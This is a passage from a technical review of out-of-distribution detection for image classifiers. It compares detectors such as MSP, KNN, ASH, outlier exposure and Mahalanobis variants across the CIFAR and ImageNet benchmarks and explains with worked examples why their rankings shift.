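MOS beat the MSP by about nine points even with eight random groups, so part of the gain seems to come from the new training method. Grouping classes by meaning added another 28 points. With 789 groups, MOS did worse than the MSP. Most classes were then alone or shared a group with very few others, so the network again had to separate a terrier from its look-alikes.

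These gains did not carry over to OpenOOD v1.5. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC for MOS of 72.85% on the near sets and 82.75% on the far sets, below the MSP's 76.02% and 85.23%. OpenOOD v1.5's ImageNet tests include only two of Huang and Li's four test sets, iNaturalist and Textures, and use a different network. MOS's classification accuracy was also 3.4 points below the ordinary network's, a loss that Huang and Li had almost entirely avoided. Zhang and colleagues' MOS network may therefore have trained less well, which could explain part of the poor result.

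The near sets also contain images that should be hard for MOS. An unfamiliar dog breed, for example, still belongs in the animal group, so the network is unlikely to choose "others" there. The ImageNet tests in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022) are consistent with this. MOS did best on unknown images from broad categories outside the known ones, while the MSP was more sensitive to fine distinctions. But this doesn't explain why MOS also trailed on OpenOOD's far sets.

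In the full-spectrum test, where the known images include blurred and restyled ones, MOS performed best. Its near-set AUROC fell to 66.17%, the smallest drop of any method in the comparison, while the MSP's fell to 60.79%. A blurred dog may still be recognizable as an animal when its breed is not, which would explain why broad groups help here.

### The MSP across four benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5 is another way to check whether more classes make detection harder, because it includes classifiers with 10, 100, 200 and 1,000 classes. The MSP figures, from Zhang and colleagues, are percentages.

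| Known data | Classes | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.03 | 90.73 | 95.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 77.25 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 86.37 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 76.02 | 85.23 | 76.18 |

AUROC does not always fall from one row to the next, so class count alone does not determine difficulty. On the far sets, CIFAR-100 is the hardest of the four datasets, and ImageNet-200 is almost as easy as CIFAR-10 despite having twenty times as many classes. On the near sets, difficulty follows class count more closely, but ImageNet-200 is again easier than CIFAR-100.

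The CIFAR and ImageNet rows use different image sizes and different unknown sets, so comparing them is misleading. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a fairer comparison because their classifiers share a network design and are tested on the same far sets. The score on the far sets is 13 points lower with 100 classes than with 10, but CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class.

ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K use the same unknown images. Going from 200 classes to 1,000 lowers scores by 7.3 points on the near sets and 4.9 on the far ones, even though the network grows from 18 layers to 50. Within each family, then, the benchmark with more classes is harder, but the number of classes is a poor guide to difficulty when the images and test sets change too.

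Accuracy is a somewhat better guide to detection performance than the number of classes. Ranking the four classifiers by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by near-OOD AUROC, but not by far-OOD AUROC. Four classifiers are too few to establish a rule, but the match agrees with Vaze and colleagues' finding that accuracy and detection tend to improve together. It also fits the explanation that similar classes make an image harder both to label and to recognize as known.

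### How more classes can help

Additional classes can also teach a classifier to notice differences it would otherwise ignore. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, analysed this first for a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of its inputs. If the known classes have average positions $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, they define the semantic difference space as

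$$\mathcal{S} = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \dots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

This space contains every direction in which the class averages differ. Under the model's assumptions, training makes the classifier insensitive to all other directions.

Suppose two known classes have averages at (0, 0) and (4, 0). They differ only horizontally, so the classifier learns to ignore vertical position. It therefore can't distinguish the first class from unknown images centred on (0, 9), and it still couldn't if they were even higher. Adding a third known class at (0, 4) makes vertical position matter, so the unknown images' height can now affect the output. The differences between $k$ class averages can span up to $k-1$ dimensions, so a classifier with more classes can respond to more kinds of difference.

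The result holds only for round, equally spread classes and fully trained classifiers. It also covers only which differences can affect the output, so a detector may still rank the images wrongly. Real classifiers also remain somewhat sensitive to the other directions. In Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test, changes in style and image quality lowered most detectors' near-set AUROC by more than ten points, although neither changes an image's class.

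Long and colleagues conclude that the choice of unknown test images should depend on the classes a classifier was trained on. An unfamiliar dog breed is a reasonable test for an ImageNet classifier, which must learn to distinguish many breeds. It is a less reasonable test for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no reason to learn those differences because all dogs belong to one class.

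## Does a detector's rank on CIFAR predict its rank on ImageNet?

A detector's advantage on CIFAR-10 often doesn't carry over to ImageNet-1K, which has larger images and more classes. The best post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets ranks 15th of 19 on ImageNet-1K's, and the best one on ImageNet-1K's ranks 16th on CIFAR-10's.

### An early test with 500 classes

In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) examined whether methods developed on datasets of at most 100 classes still worked on larger ones. They trained one ResNet-18 classifier on 500 of the ImageNet-1K classes and another on 217 of the 434 classes in Places-434, an extended version of Places365. They didn't run experiments on CIFAR, so their results can be compared directly between the two large datasets but only loosely with the earlier small-scale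 work.

Each classifier had to reject random noise, images from the other dataset, and images from classes left out of its training. The table gives Roady and colleagues' AUROC figures, in per cent, for the last two tests. OpenMax uses an image's distance from the class averages to estimate the probability that the image belongs to no known class. The one-class SVM draws a single boundary around the features of all the training images.

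| Detector | ImageNet known, Places unknown | ImageNet, held-out classes | Places known, ImageNet unknown | Places, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.3 | 78.5 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| ODIN | 90.6 | 85.2 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
| OpenMax | 79.2 | 74.1 | 79.7 | 62.5 |
| One-class SVM | 82.8 | 69.6 | 62.4 | 61.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.4 |

ODIN was the best detector on both ImageNet tests and the worst on both Places tests, where it did slightly worse than guessing. Mahalanobis came last on both ImageNet tests but first on the held-out Places classes. The ImageNet and Places classifiers have the same design, so changing the known data was enough to nearly reverse the ranking.

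Roady and colleagues noticed that scores based on the classifier's output worked better when the classifier was more accurate. The ImageNet classifier got 78% of known images right and the Places classifier only 55%. This difference could explain why MSP and ODIN did badly on Places, but not why Mahalanobis did badly on ImageNet. In their abstract, they call ODIN's two techniques, temperature scaling and small pixel changes, the best choice for large-scale datasets, which fits the ImageNet columns but not the Places ones.

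Training the classifier to give each class its own yes-or-no output lowered every detector's AUROC on the held-out ImageNet classes. Another method adds background images to the training data and teaches the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes for those images. This raised the MSP's AUROC from 82.3% to 91.0% for ImageNet against Places, but only from 78.5% to 79.5% on the held-out ImageNet classes. ODIN gained five points against Places and less than half a point on the held-out classes.

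Roady and colleagues concluded that training with background images helps less as the unknown images become harder to detect. But the ImageNet classifier's background images came from Places, as did the unknown images in the test that improved most, so the training may simply have taught the classifier what Places photographs look like.

### The same detectors on CIFAR and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues ran nearly all the detectors in OpenOOD v1.5 on both CIFAR and ImageNet, so the results can be compared directly. The table gives AUROC in per cent for ten of these detectors, written as near-OOD/far-OOD.

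| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| MaxLogit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
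| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 / 57.55 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 72.96 / 90.25 |
| RotPred | 92.68 / 96.62 | 81.59 / 92.56 | 76.52 / 90.00 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 / 96.74 | 82.66 / 93.04 | 74.62 / 91.54 |

KNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of its nearest training images. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that doesn't fit the pattern of the training features. ASH removes most of the values in one of the network's later layers and simplifies the rest before computing the logits. The methods in the last two rows require special training.

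Some detectors' results relative to the MSP change greatly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. On the far sets, ASH trails the MSP by 12 points for CIFAR-10 but leads it by more than ten for ImageNet-1K. GradNorm is barely better than guessing on CIFAR-10, yet it beats the MSP by five points on ImageNet-1K's far sets. On the near sets, KNN drops from nearly three points ahead of the MSP for CIFAR-10 to five behind for ImageNet-1K.

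Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a single winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in the papers that introduced the methods. This might explain why designers ended up with detectors suited to different datasets, but it can't explain the differences within OpenOOD v1.5, which runs every detector on the same test sets.

### Measuring the agreement

Spearman's rank correlation turns the agreement between two rankings into a single number. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ detectors without ties, it is

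$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s two ranks.

The correlations below are arithmetic on Zhang and colleagues' published averages, not results that they report. Nineteen post-hoc detectors have near-OOD scores on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. Listed from best to worst on CIFAR-10, their ranks on ImageNet-1K are

15, 4, 14, 3, 7, 9, 8, 6, 2, 17, 10, 11, 18, 5, 12, 1, 19, 16, 13.

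The first is KNN, whose rank changes from 1 to 15, so it contributes $14^2 = 196$ to the sum. ASH, which goes from 16 to 1, contributes 225. The whole sum is 824, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 824}{19 \times 360} \approx 0.28$$

Two random orderings of 19 items would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. Several of the detectors are also variants of the same idea, so they aren't independent. The CIFAR-10 ranking is therefore a weak guide to the ImageNet-1K ranking at best. Only two of the top five detectors on CIFAR-10 are also in the top five on ImageNet-1K, and five detectors picked at random would include 1.3 of that top five on average.

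Much of the remaining agreement comes from detectors that do badly on ImageNet-1K. Four of the 19 score below 65% there, and two of these are also near the bottom on CIFAR-10. Without the four, the sum of squared differences for the other 15 is 612, and the correlation becomes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 612}{15 \times 224} \approx -0.09$$

This comparison is closer to what a researcher choosing between competent detectors would ask. But it selects detectors by their ImageNet results, which nobody would know in advance, and leaving out low ImageNet scores tends to weaken a correlation. The comparison doesn't show that the true relationship is negative.

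Other selections raise the correlation. KNN, ViM and ASH together account for two-thirds of the original sum, and without them the correlation for the remaining 16 detectors is about 0.69, although this selection was also made after seeing the results. Many detectors rank roughly the same on both datasets, but a few move almost from one end of the ranking to the other. These few include the best detectors on each dataset, so the correlation is low among the top detectors, which matter most.

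Ranks also exaggerate tiny differences. On CIFAR-10's near sets, OpenMax, the energy score and MaxLogit rank sixth, seventh and eighth, but they are only 0.1 points apart, much less than each varies between training runs. Such small gaps can't explain the changes in rank of KNN or ASH, which involve differences of many AUROC points.

The choice of unknown images affects detector rankings more on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10. The near-OOD and far-OOD rankings of the 19 detectors have a correlation of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.42 on ImageNet-1K. Either ranking would therefore do for choosing a detector on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K, ViM, for example, ranks third on the far sets and 14th on the near ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the near and far scores on ImageNet-1K as roughly proportional, but the relationship is too loose to predict a detector's rank.

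### Is it the data or the network?

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K tests use different networks as well as different images. The ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 were trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), while the ImageNet-1K results come from a published ResNet-50.

Comparing all four benchmarks helps separate the effect of the data from that of the network. The correlations below cover the same 19 detectors and are again calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results.

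| Benchmarks compared | Same network design? | Near-OOD correlation | Far-OOD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | yes | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 | yes | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K | no | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 | yes | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K | no | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | no | 0.83 | 0.76 |

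Detectors rank quite differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, although both sets of results come from ResNet-18. ASH's far-OOD score rises from 78.49% on CIFAR-10 to 93.90% on ImageNet-200, so the larger network used for ImageNet-1K can't be the only cause of its success there.

Image size doesn't seem to be the main cause either. CIFAR-100 has the same 32×32 images as CIFAR-10, but its near-OOD ranking is much closer to ImageNet-200's than to CIFAR-10's. In far-OOD detection, ASH trails the MSP by 12.2 points on CIFAR-10 but leads it by 2.8 on CIFAR-100, even though the two benchmarks share their far-OOD sets, image size and network design. They differ in their known data, since CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images per class. Because these two differences occur together, the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

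KNN's near-OOD lead over the MSP disappears more gradually. KNN leads by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, but trails by 0.1 on CIFAR-100, 1.8 on ImageNet-200 and 4.9 on ImageNet-1K. On the far-OOD sets, however, KNN beats the MSP on all four benchmarks.

CIFAR-100 therefore looks better than CIFAR-10 for testing a detector meant for ImageNet, but its ranking is less reliable than a correlation of 0.69 suggests. Without the four detectors that do badly on ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD correlation falls to 0.39, and the correlation between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K falls to 0.66. The top seven detectors on CIFAR-100's near sets are within one point of each other, so their exact order means little.

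A detector's rank on ImageNet also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50 and with two vision transformers. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse with the transformers, while RMDS, a variant of Mahalanobis that corrects for how unusual an image is relative to the training data as a whole, did much better. The transformers classified about 81% of known images correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50, but did not detect unknown images noticeably better overall.

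The training recipe can also change which detector wins. On ImageNet-200's near sets, the MSP beats ASH by one point after ordinary training. Its lead grows to nearly five points after training with RegMixup, which adds blends of two images to the training data, because the MSP improves slightly and ASH loses three points. On ImageNet-1K, training with AugMix, which blends each image with distorted versions of itself, raises ASH from 78.17% to 82.16% but the MSP only from 76.02% to 77.49%. A ranking of post-hoc detectors therefore depends on how the classifier was trained as well as on the dataset.

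Roady and colleagues varied the network more systematically, using ResNets with 10 to 152 layers. Detection improved roughly in line with classification accuracy, and depth made no clear difference between networks of similar accuracy. This suggests that the number of layers matters less than how well the network has learned its classes, though the result is about detection performance in general, not how detectors rank.

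### Methods that change the training

On CIFAR-10, the two strongest methods that use no outlier images both change how the classifier is trained. RotPred adds a second output that predicts how far an image has been rotated, and uses both outputs for detection. LogitNorm scales the logit vector to a fixed length during both training and testing.

The scaling is meant to prevent overconfidence. If a network doubles its logits from 5, 2 and 1 to 10, 4 and 2, its top probability rises from 0.94 to over 0.99, although the ratios between the logits stay the same. Ordinary training encourages this because it makes the classifier more confident about training images it already labels correctly. LogitNorm divides each set of logits by its length, so both sets become the same and making the logits larger no longer raises the confidence used in training.

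On CIFAR-10, RotPred and LogitNorm beat the best post-hoc detector by about two points on the near sets and three on the far ones. On ImageNet-1K, neither comes close to ASH on the far sets. RotPred still beats the MSP by half a point on the near sets, but LogitNorm falls below it.

Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the more elaborate training might need larger networks or more time. This is plausible given their ImageNet-1K setup, because where they had no official trained network for a method, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for another 30 epochs at a low learning rate. That may not have been enough for it to learn a very different kind of output.

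Short training can't easily explain the results on CIFAR-100, because Zhang and colleagues trained the networks for the usual 100 epochs and used the official settings where they could. On CIFAR-100's near sets, RotPred scores 76.43% and LogitNorm 78.47%, both below the MSP's 80.27%, although Zhang and colleagues describe training methods as strong on both CIFAR datasets. RotPred still has the highest score on the far sets, at 88.40%. Much of the training methods' near-OOD advantage therefore disappears when the number of classes rises from ten to 100, even though the images and network are no larger.

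Some training methods do well on ImageNet. On ImageNet-200's far sets, NPOS, which trains with artificial outliers, scores 94.49%, slightly more than any post-hoc detector does after ordinary training. The closest is ASH with 93.90%, but ASH reaches 95.01% when the classifier is trained with PixMix, a training method that blends images. NPOS has no ImageNet-1K result, so it is unknown whether it would do as well there.

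### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure (OE) trains the classifier on two kinds of image at once. It learns to label the known images as usual and to give every class the same probability for a separate collection of outliers. For a known image $x$ with correct class $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the training loss is

$$L = -\log S_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log S_i(x')$$

where $N$ is the number of classes, $S_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers.

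If a three-class network gives an outlier logits of 5, 2 and 1, the outlier's part of the loss, before weighting, is 2.40. If all three logits are equal, each class has probability one-third and this part of the loss falls to its minimum of 1.10. Training therefore pushes the network towards low confidence on the outliers, in the hope that it will also have low confidence on other unknown images. Roady and colleagues' training with background images uses the same idea and adds a term that keeps the background images' features small.

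The figures below are AUROC in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues.

| Known data | MSP, near | OE, near | MSP, far | OE, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

OE has the highest near-OOD score in OpenOOD v1.5 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. It is a rare method that stays first from CIFAR to ImageNet, at least with 200 classes. But its lead over the MSP shrinks from seven or eight points on CIFAR to 1.5 on ImageNet-200, and it does worse than the MSP on ImageNet-200's far-OOD sets.

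Zhang and colleagues argue that training outliers help mainly when they resemble the unknown test images. The outliers for CIFAR come from ImageNet classes, as do the Tiny ImageNet images in the near-OOD test, although the classes don't overlap. This shared source probably explains much of the eight-point gain on CIFAR-100. But a shared source can't be sufficient, because ImageNet-200 has one too and its gain is small. Its outliers are the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes, and the SSB-hard images in its near-OOD test also come from the wider ImageNet collection. Its gain is close to the one-point gain that Roady and colleagues found for the MSP on held-out ImageNet classes.

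Outlier Exposure (OE) has no ImageNet-1K result in OpenOOD v1.5, partly because suitable outliers are hard to find at that scale. Zhang and colleagues add that no method that trains on outliers had shown success on ImageNet-1K. Roady and colleagues had already described the search for suitable background images as impractical for large datasets. A researcher training on CIFAR-10 can use hundreds of ImageNet classes as outliers, but there are far fewer obvious candidates when the classifier is trained on all 1,000.

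### Newer detectors and newer networks

OpenOOD's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods separately on each benchmark and has no combined table. This makes sense because the rankings differ so much, but even a rank on one benchmark is based on an average over very different test sets.

*RankOOD* (2025), which proposes a detector based on the order in which a classifier ranks its classes, shows that even with CIFAR-10 as the training set, the ranking of detectors can change with the out-of-distribution dataset. A version of Mahalanobis that combines several layers of the network has an FPR95 of 1.3% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, against 23.6% for the MSP, but 94.2% on Places365, against 42.5% for the MSP. A paper that tested only on MNIST could present this detector as an almost complete solution. Even on CIFAR-10's near sets,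 the paper's new method is among the top five in only two of the three columns (two datasets and their average).

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tests whether detectors keep their rankings across datasets when the network stays the same. It uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. The same CLIP network can therefore be used for CIFAR-10, ImageNet-1K or any other set of classes without further training. Even so, a detector called GL-MCM does best on ImageNet-1K, while MaxLogit does best on CIFAR-10. Because the network is the same in both cases, this result supports the evidence from OpenOOD v1.5 that the data alone can reorder detectors.

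The study covers seventeen sets of known classes, including food, pets and satellite images. Every detector it tests has an FPR95 of at least 89% on one or more of them, so even the detector with the best average can fail almost completely on a particular user's images.

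## Why do distance-based detectors lose their lead on ImageNet?

The Mahalanobis detector and KNN both score an image by how far its features are from those of the training images. On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets, both perform worse than the MSP, and Mahalanobis is only about five points better than guessing. Much of the Mahalanobis detector's poor performance comes from a mismatch between its formula and the features of many networks, and simple changes to the formula recover most of the lost performance.

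### How the Mahalanobis detector works

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built their detector on a trained classifier's feature vector, $\phi(x)$. The basic version has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their feature vectors.
2. Average the vectors of each class $c$ to get its mean, $\mu_c$.
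3. Measure how the vectors spread around their own class means, pooling all classes into one covariance matrix, $\Sigma$.
4. For a new image, compute the distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

With $N_c$ training images in class $c$ and $N$ in total, the formulas are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i) \qquad\qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

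$$M(x) = -\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the last line measures each difference relative to the usual spread in that direction. If known features typically vary by 2 in one direction and by 0.5 in another, a shift of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second.

The formula suits features that form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around each class mean, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues pointed out that if features are distributed this way, the correct class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. They argued that a softmax classifier's features might therefore be distributed this way too. But other kinds of features can also produce softmax probabilities, so the classifier's features need not be Gaussian. As a check, they assigned CIFAR and SVHN test images to the nearest class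 mean and got about the same accuracy as the softmax. This shows that the class means are in sensible places, but it is only weak evidence about the shape of the clouds.

### Where the lead on CIFAR came from

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the basic score. One shifts the pixels slightly to raise the score, much as ODIN does. The other computes a distance at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum. The table gives their results in per cent for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unknown data.

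| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.53 | 89.88 |
| ODIN | 13.45 | 96.65 |
| Mahalanobis, basic score | 45.49 | 93.92 |
| Mahalanobis with pixel shift | 7.74 | 98.30 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.55 | 98.37 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.58 | 99.14 |

The basic score beat the MSP but was far behind ODIN, so the record result depended on the additions. These needed tuning, which Lee and colleagues did with 1,000 images from each pair of known and unknown datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and LSUN as the unknown, the tuned detector had an FPR95 of 9.1% on a ResNet, compared with 54.4% for ODIN.

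They also tuned the detector without any unknown images, using known images altered to fool the network instead. FPR95 rose to 43.4% on the same LSUN test and from 8.1% to 58.1% on SVHN. Both results were still better than ODIN's with the same kind of tuning. With a DenseNet, the LSUN result hardly changed, so the size of the increase depended on the network.

The choice of unknown data probably also helped distance-based detectors. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often separated LSUN and Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-10 better than the final features did. Early layers respond mainly to edges and fine texture, so we would expect this result if the images contained the resizing noise common in those test sets. Lee and colleagues' main comparison did not include the harder pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

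*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignores class labels detected unknown images as well as the original. This is another reason to doubt that the score's success came from recognizing classes. On such tests, measuring how much an image differs from the training data as a whole seems to be enough.

Zhang and colleagues did not tune on the test datasets, and the Mahalanobis detector did not lead in their CIFAR-10 results. The basic version scored below the MSP, and the version that uses several layers did much worse, with an AUROC of 60.43% on the near-OOD datasets and 73.90% on the far-OOD ones.

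### What happens on ImageNet

On Huang and Li's four ImageNet test sets, Mahalanobis had an average AUROC of 62.02%, compared with 79.29% for the MSP. It also took 145 minutes to process 60,000 images, while the MSP took three minutes on the same network.

The Textures result suggests that the detector worked well on some images and poorly on others. Its AUROC of 72.10% was lower than the MSP's 74.45%, but its FPR95 was far better, at 52.23% against 82.73%. It therefore rejected nearly half of the textures at a threshold that kept 95% of known images. Those textures account for at least 45 points of its AUROC, so it must have ranked the remaining textures about as well as chance.

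In OpenOOD v1.5, the detector's score on the near sets drops from 84.20% on CIFAR-10 to 58.69% on CIFAR-100, with the same image size and network design, and is only a little lower on ImageNet-1K, at 55.44%. Most of the drop happens before ImageNet, so large photographs can't be the main cause.

Tajwar and colleagues suspected that their small-data tests had too few images to estimate the covariance matrix. That problem cannot explain the ImageNet result either, because ImageNet-1K has more than a million training images.

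### Subtracting what all classes share

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examined which directions in feature space contribute to the distance. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, images from both datasets were about equally far from the class means. The Mahalanobis distance adds up all directions, so the many uninformative ones obscured the difference.

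Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training images together, ignoring their labels. It then subtracts the distance to this overall cloud from the distance to each class:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c) \;-\; (\phi(x)-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. The score is again the negative of the smallest value over all classes. The two terms nearly cancel in a direction where the classes do not differ.

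Suppose two equally large known classes are centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. Their combined data has a mean of (0, 0), a vertical variance of 1 and a horizontal variance of 10, of which 9 comes from the gap between the class means.

| Image | Position | Distance to nearest class | Distance to all known images | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, with an unusual height | (3, 2.5) | 6.25 | 7.15 | −0.90 |
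| Unknown, between the classes | (1, 0) | 4.00 | 0.10 | 3.90 |

The ordinary distance ranks the known image as more suspicious because it includes an unusual height that carries no information about class. The relative distance ranks the two images correctly.

In Ren and colleagues' test with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, the relative distance raised AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01%, just above the MSP's 80.14%. OpenOOD v1.5 reports a much larger gain on ImageNet-1K, where the relative distance reaches 76.99% on the near sets and 86.38% on the far ones, about a point better than the MSP on each. OpenOOD v1.5 used the same ResNet-50 for both versions of the distance, so the network's features contained enough information to match the MSP, but the original formula made poor use of it.

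The subtraction also discards useful information. In the example, an image at (3, 100) would have a relative distance of −0.90, the same as the known image, although it lies very far from everything in the training set. The subtracted term is in effect the label-free distance that worked so well on the old CIFAR tests. It can help detect images that look nothing like the training data, even if it hinders detection when known and unknown images are similar.

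The correction may be unnecessary when the features already suit the original formula. Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer, pretrained on a larger dataset, on the same CIFAR pair. Before fine-tuning, the relative distance scored 79.91% and the ordinary distance 67.19%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance was slightly ahead, at 94.42% against 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the features that didn't help distinguish the classes.

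### The trouble with feature length

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) starts from a case in which the Mahalanobis detector performs worse with the more accurate of two strong ImageNet classifiers. A SwinV2 transformer classified 87.1% of known images correctly, compared with 84.5% for another vision transformer, trained with a recipe called augreg. But with Mahalanobis as the detector, SwinV2 wrongly accepted 58.2% of NINCO's unknown images, while the augreg network accepted only 31.3%.

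They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, meaning the square root of the sum of squared features. The Gaussian assumption makes a definite prediction about length. If the features of a class have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, their lengths should cluster around

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. The SwinV2 network has 1,024 features. If these were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the typical length would be 32, and nearly all vectors would have lengths between 30 and 34, because high and low values average out over so many features.

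Real features are correlated, so Müller and Hein drew simulated features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2. The lengths of the simulated features still varied little, while those of the real training features varied far more, both between and within classes, and had long tails. The augreg network's feature lengths were roughly as predicted.

The assumption that all classes have the same spread was no more accurate. Müller and Hein measured how much each class's variance differs from the shared variance, where 0 means the two are identical. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for the augreg network.

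These mismatches let the length of feature vectors interfere with detection. On SwinV2, the detector tended to treat images with short feature vectors as known and images with long ones as unknown, whether or not they belonged to a known class. Müller and Hein confirmed this by rescaling only the feature vectors of the NINCO images. The detector rejected every NINCO image when they doubled the lengths and accepted every one when they halved them. It even accepted a vector of zeros, presumably because the varying lengths inflate the covariance matrix, which makes the measured distance to the origin small.

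This also explains why Mahalanobis can fail on easy images. Bitterwolf and colleagues devised 17 tests with synthetic images, such as noise and single colours, which any detector ought to reject. Mahalanobis with SwinV2 accepted more than a tenth of the images in 10 of these tests. Plain images often activate a network only weakly and so produce short feature vectors.

### Scaling every feature vector to length one

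Müller and Hein's fix is to divide each feature vector by its length:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

The detector, which they call Mahalanobis++, then computes the class means, covariance and distances as before. This leaves only the direction of each vector.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose class A has four training images, with features (4.8, 1.4), (4.8, −1.4), (24, 7) and (24, −7). The first two vectors have length 5 and the last two have length 25. Class B has the same features with the coordinates swapped. The class means are (14.4, 0) and (0, 14.4), and the shared variance is 58.82 along each axis, with no correlation. An unknown image has features (7, 7), halfway between the directions of the two classes.

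The distances to the mean of class A are

$$\text{known } (24,7):\ \frac{9.6^2+7^2}{58.82}\approx 2.40 \qquad\qquad \text{unknown } (7,7):\ \frac{7.4^2+7^2}{58.82}\approx 1.76$$

The unknown image looks more familiar than a training image, because the covariance has to accommodate lengths that differ by a factor of five.

After scaling, both (4.8, 1.4) and (24, 7) become (0.96, 0.28), and the unknown image becomes (0.707, 0.707). The mean of class A is now (0.96, 0) and the shared variance 0.0392, so the distances are

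$$\text{known}:\ \frac{0.28^2}{0.0392} = 2.0 \qquad\qquad \text{unknown}:\ \frac{0.253^2+0.707^2}{0.0392}\approx 14.4$$

Scaling had a similar effect on real features. It lowered SwinV2's variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12, and the detector now passed all 17 tests with synthetic images. On NINCO, FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

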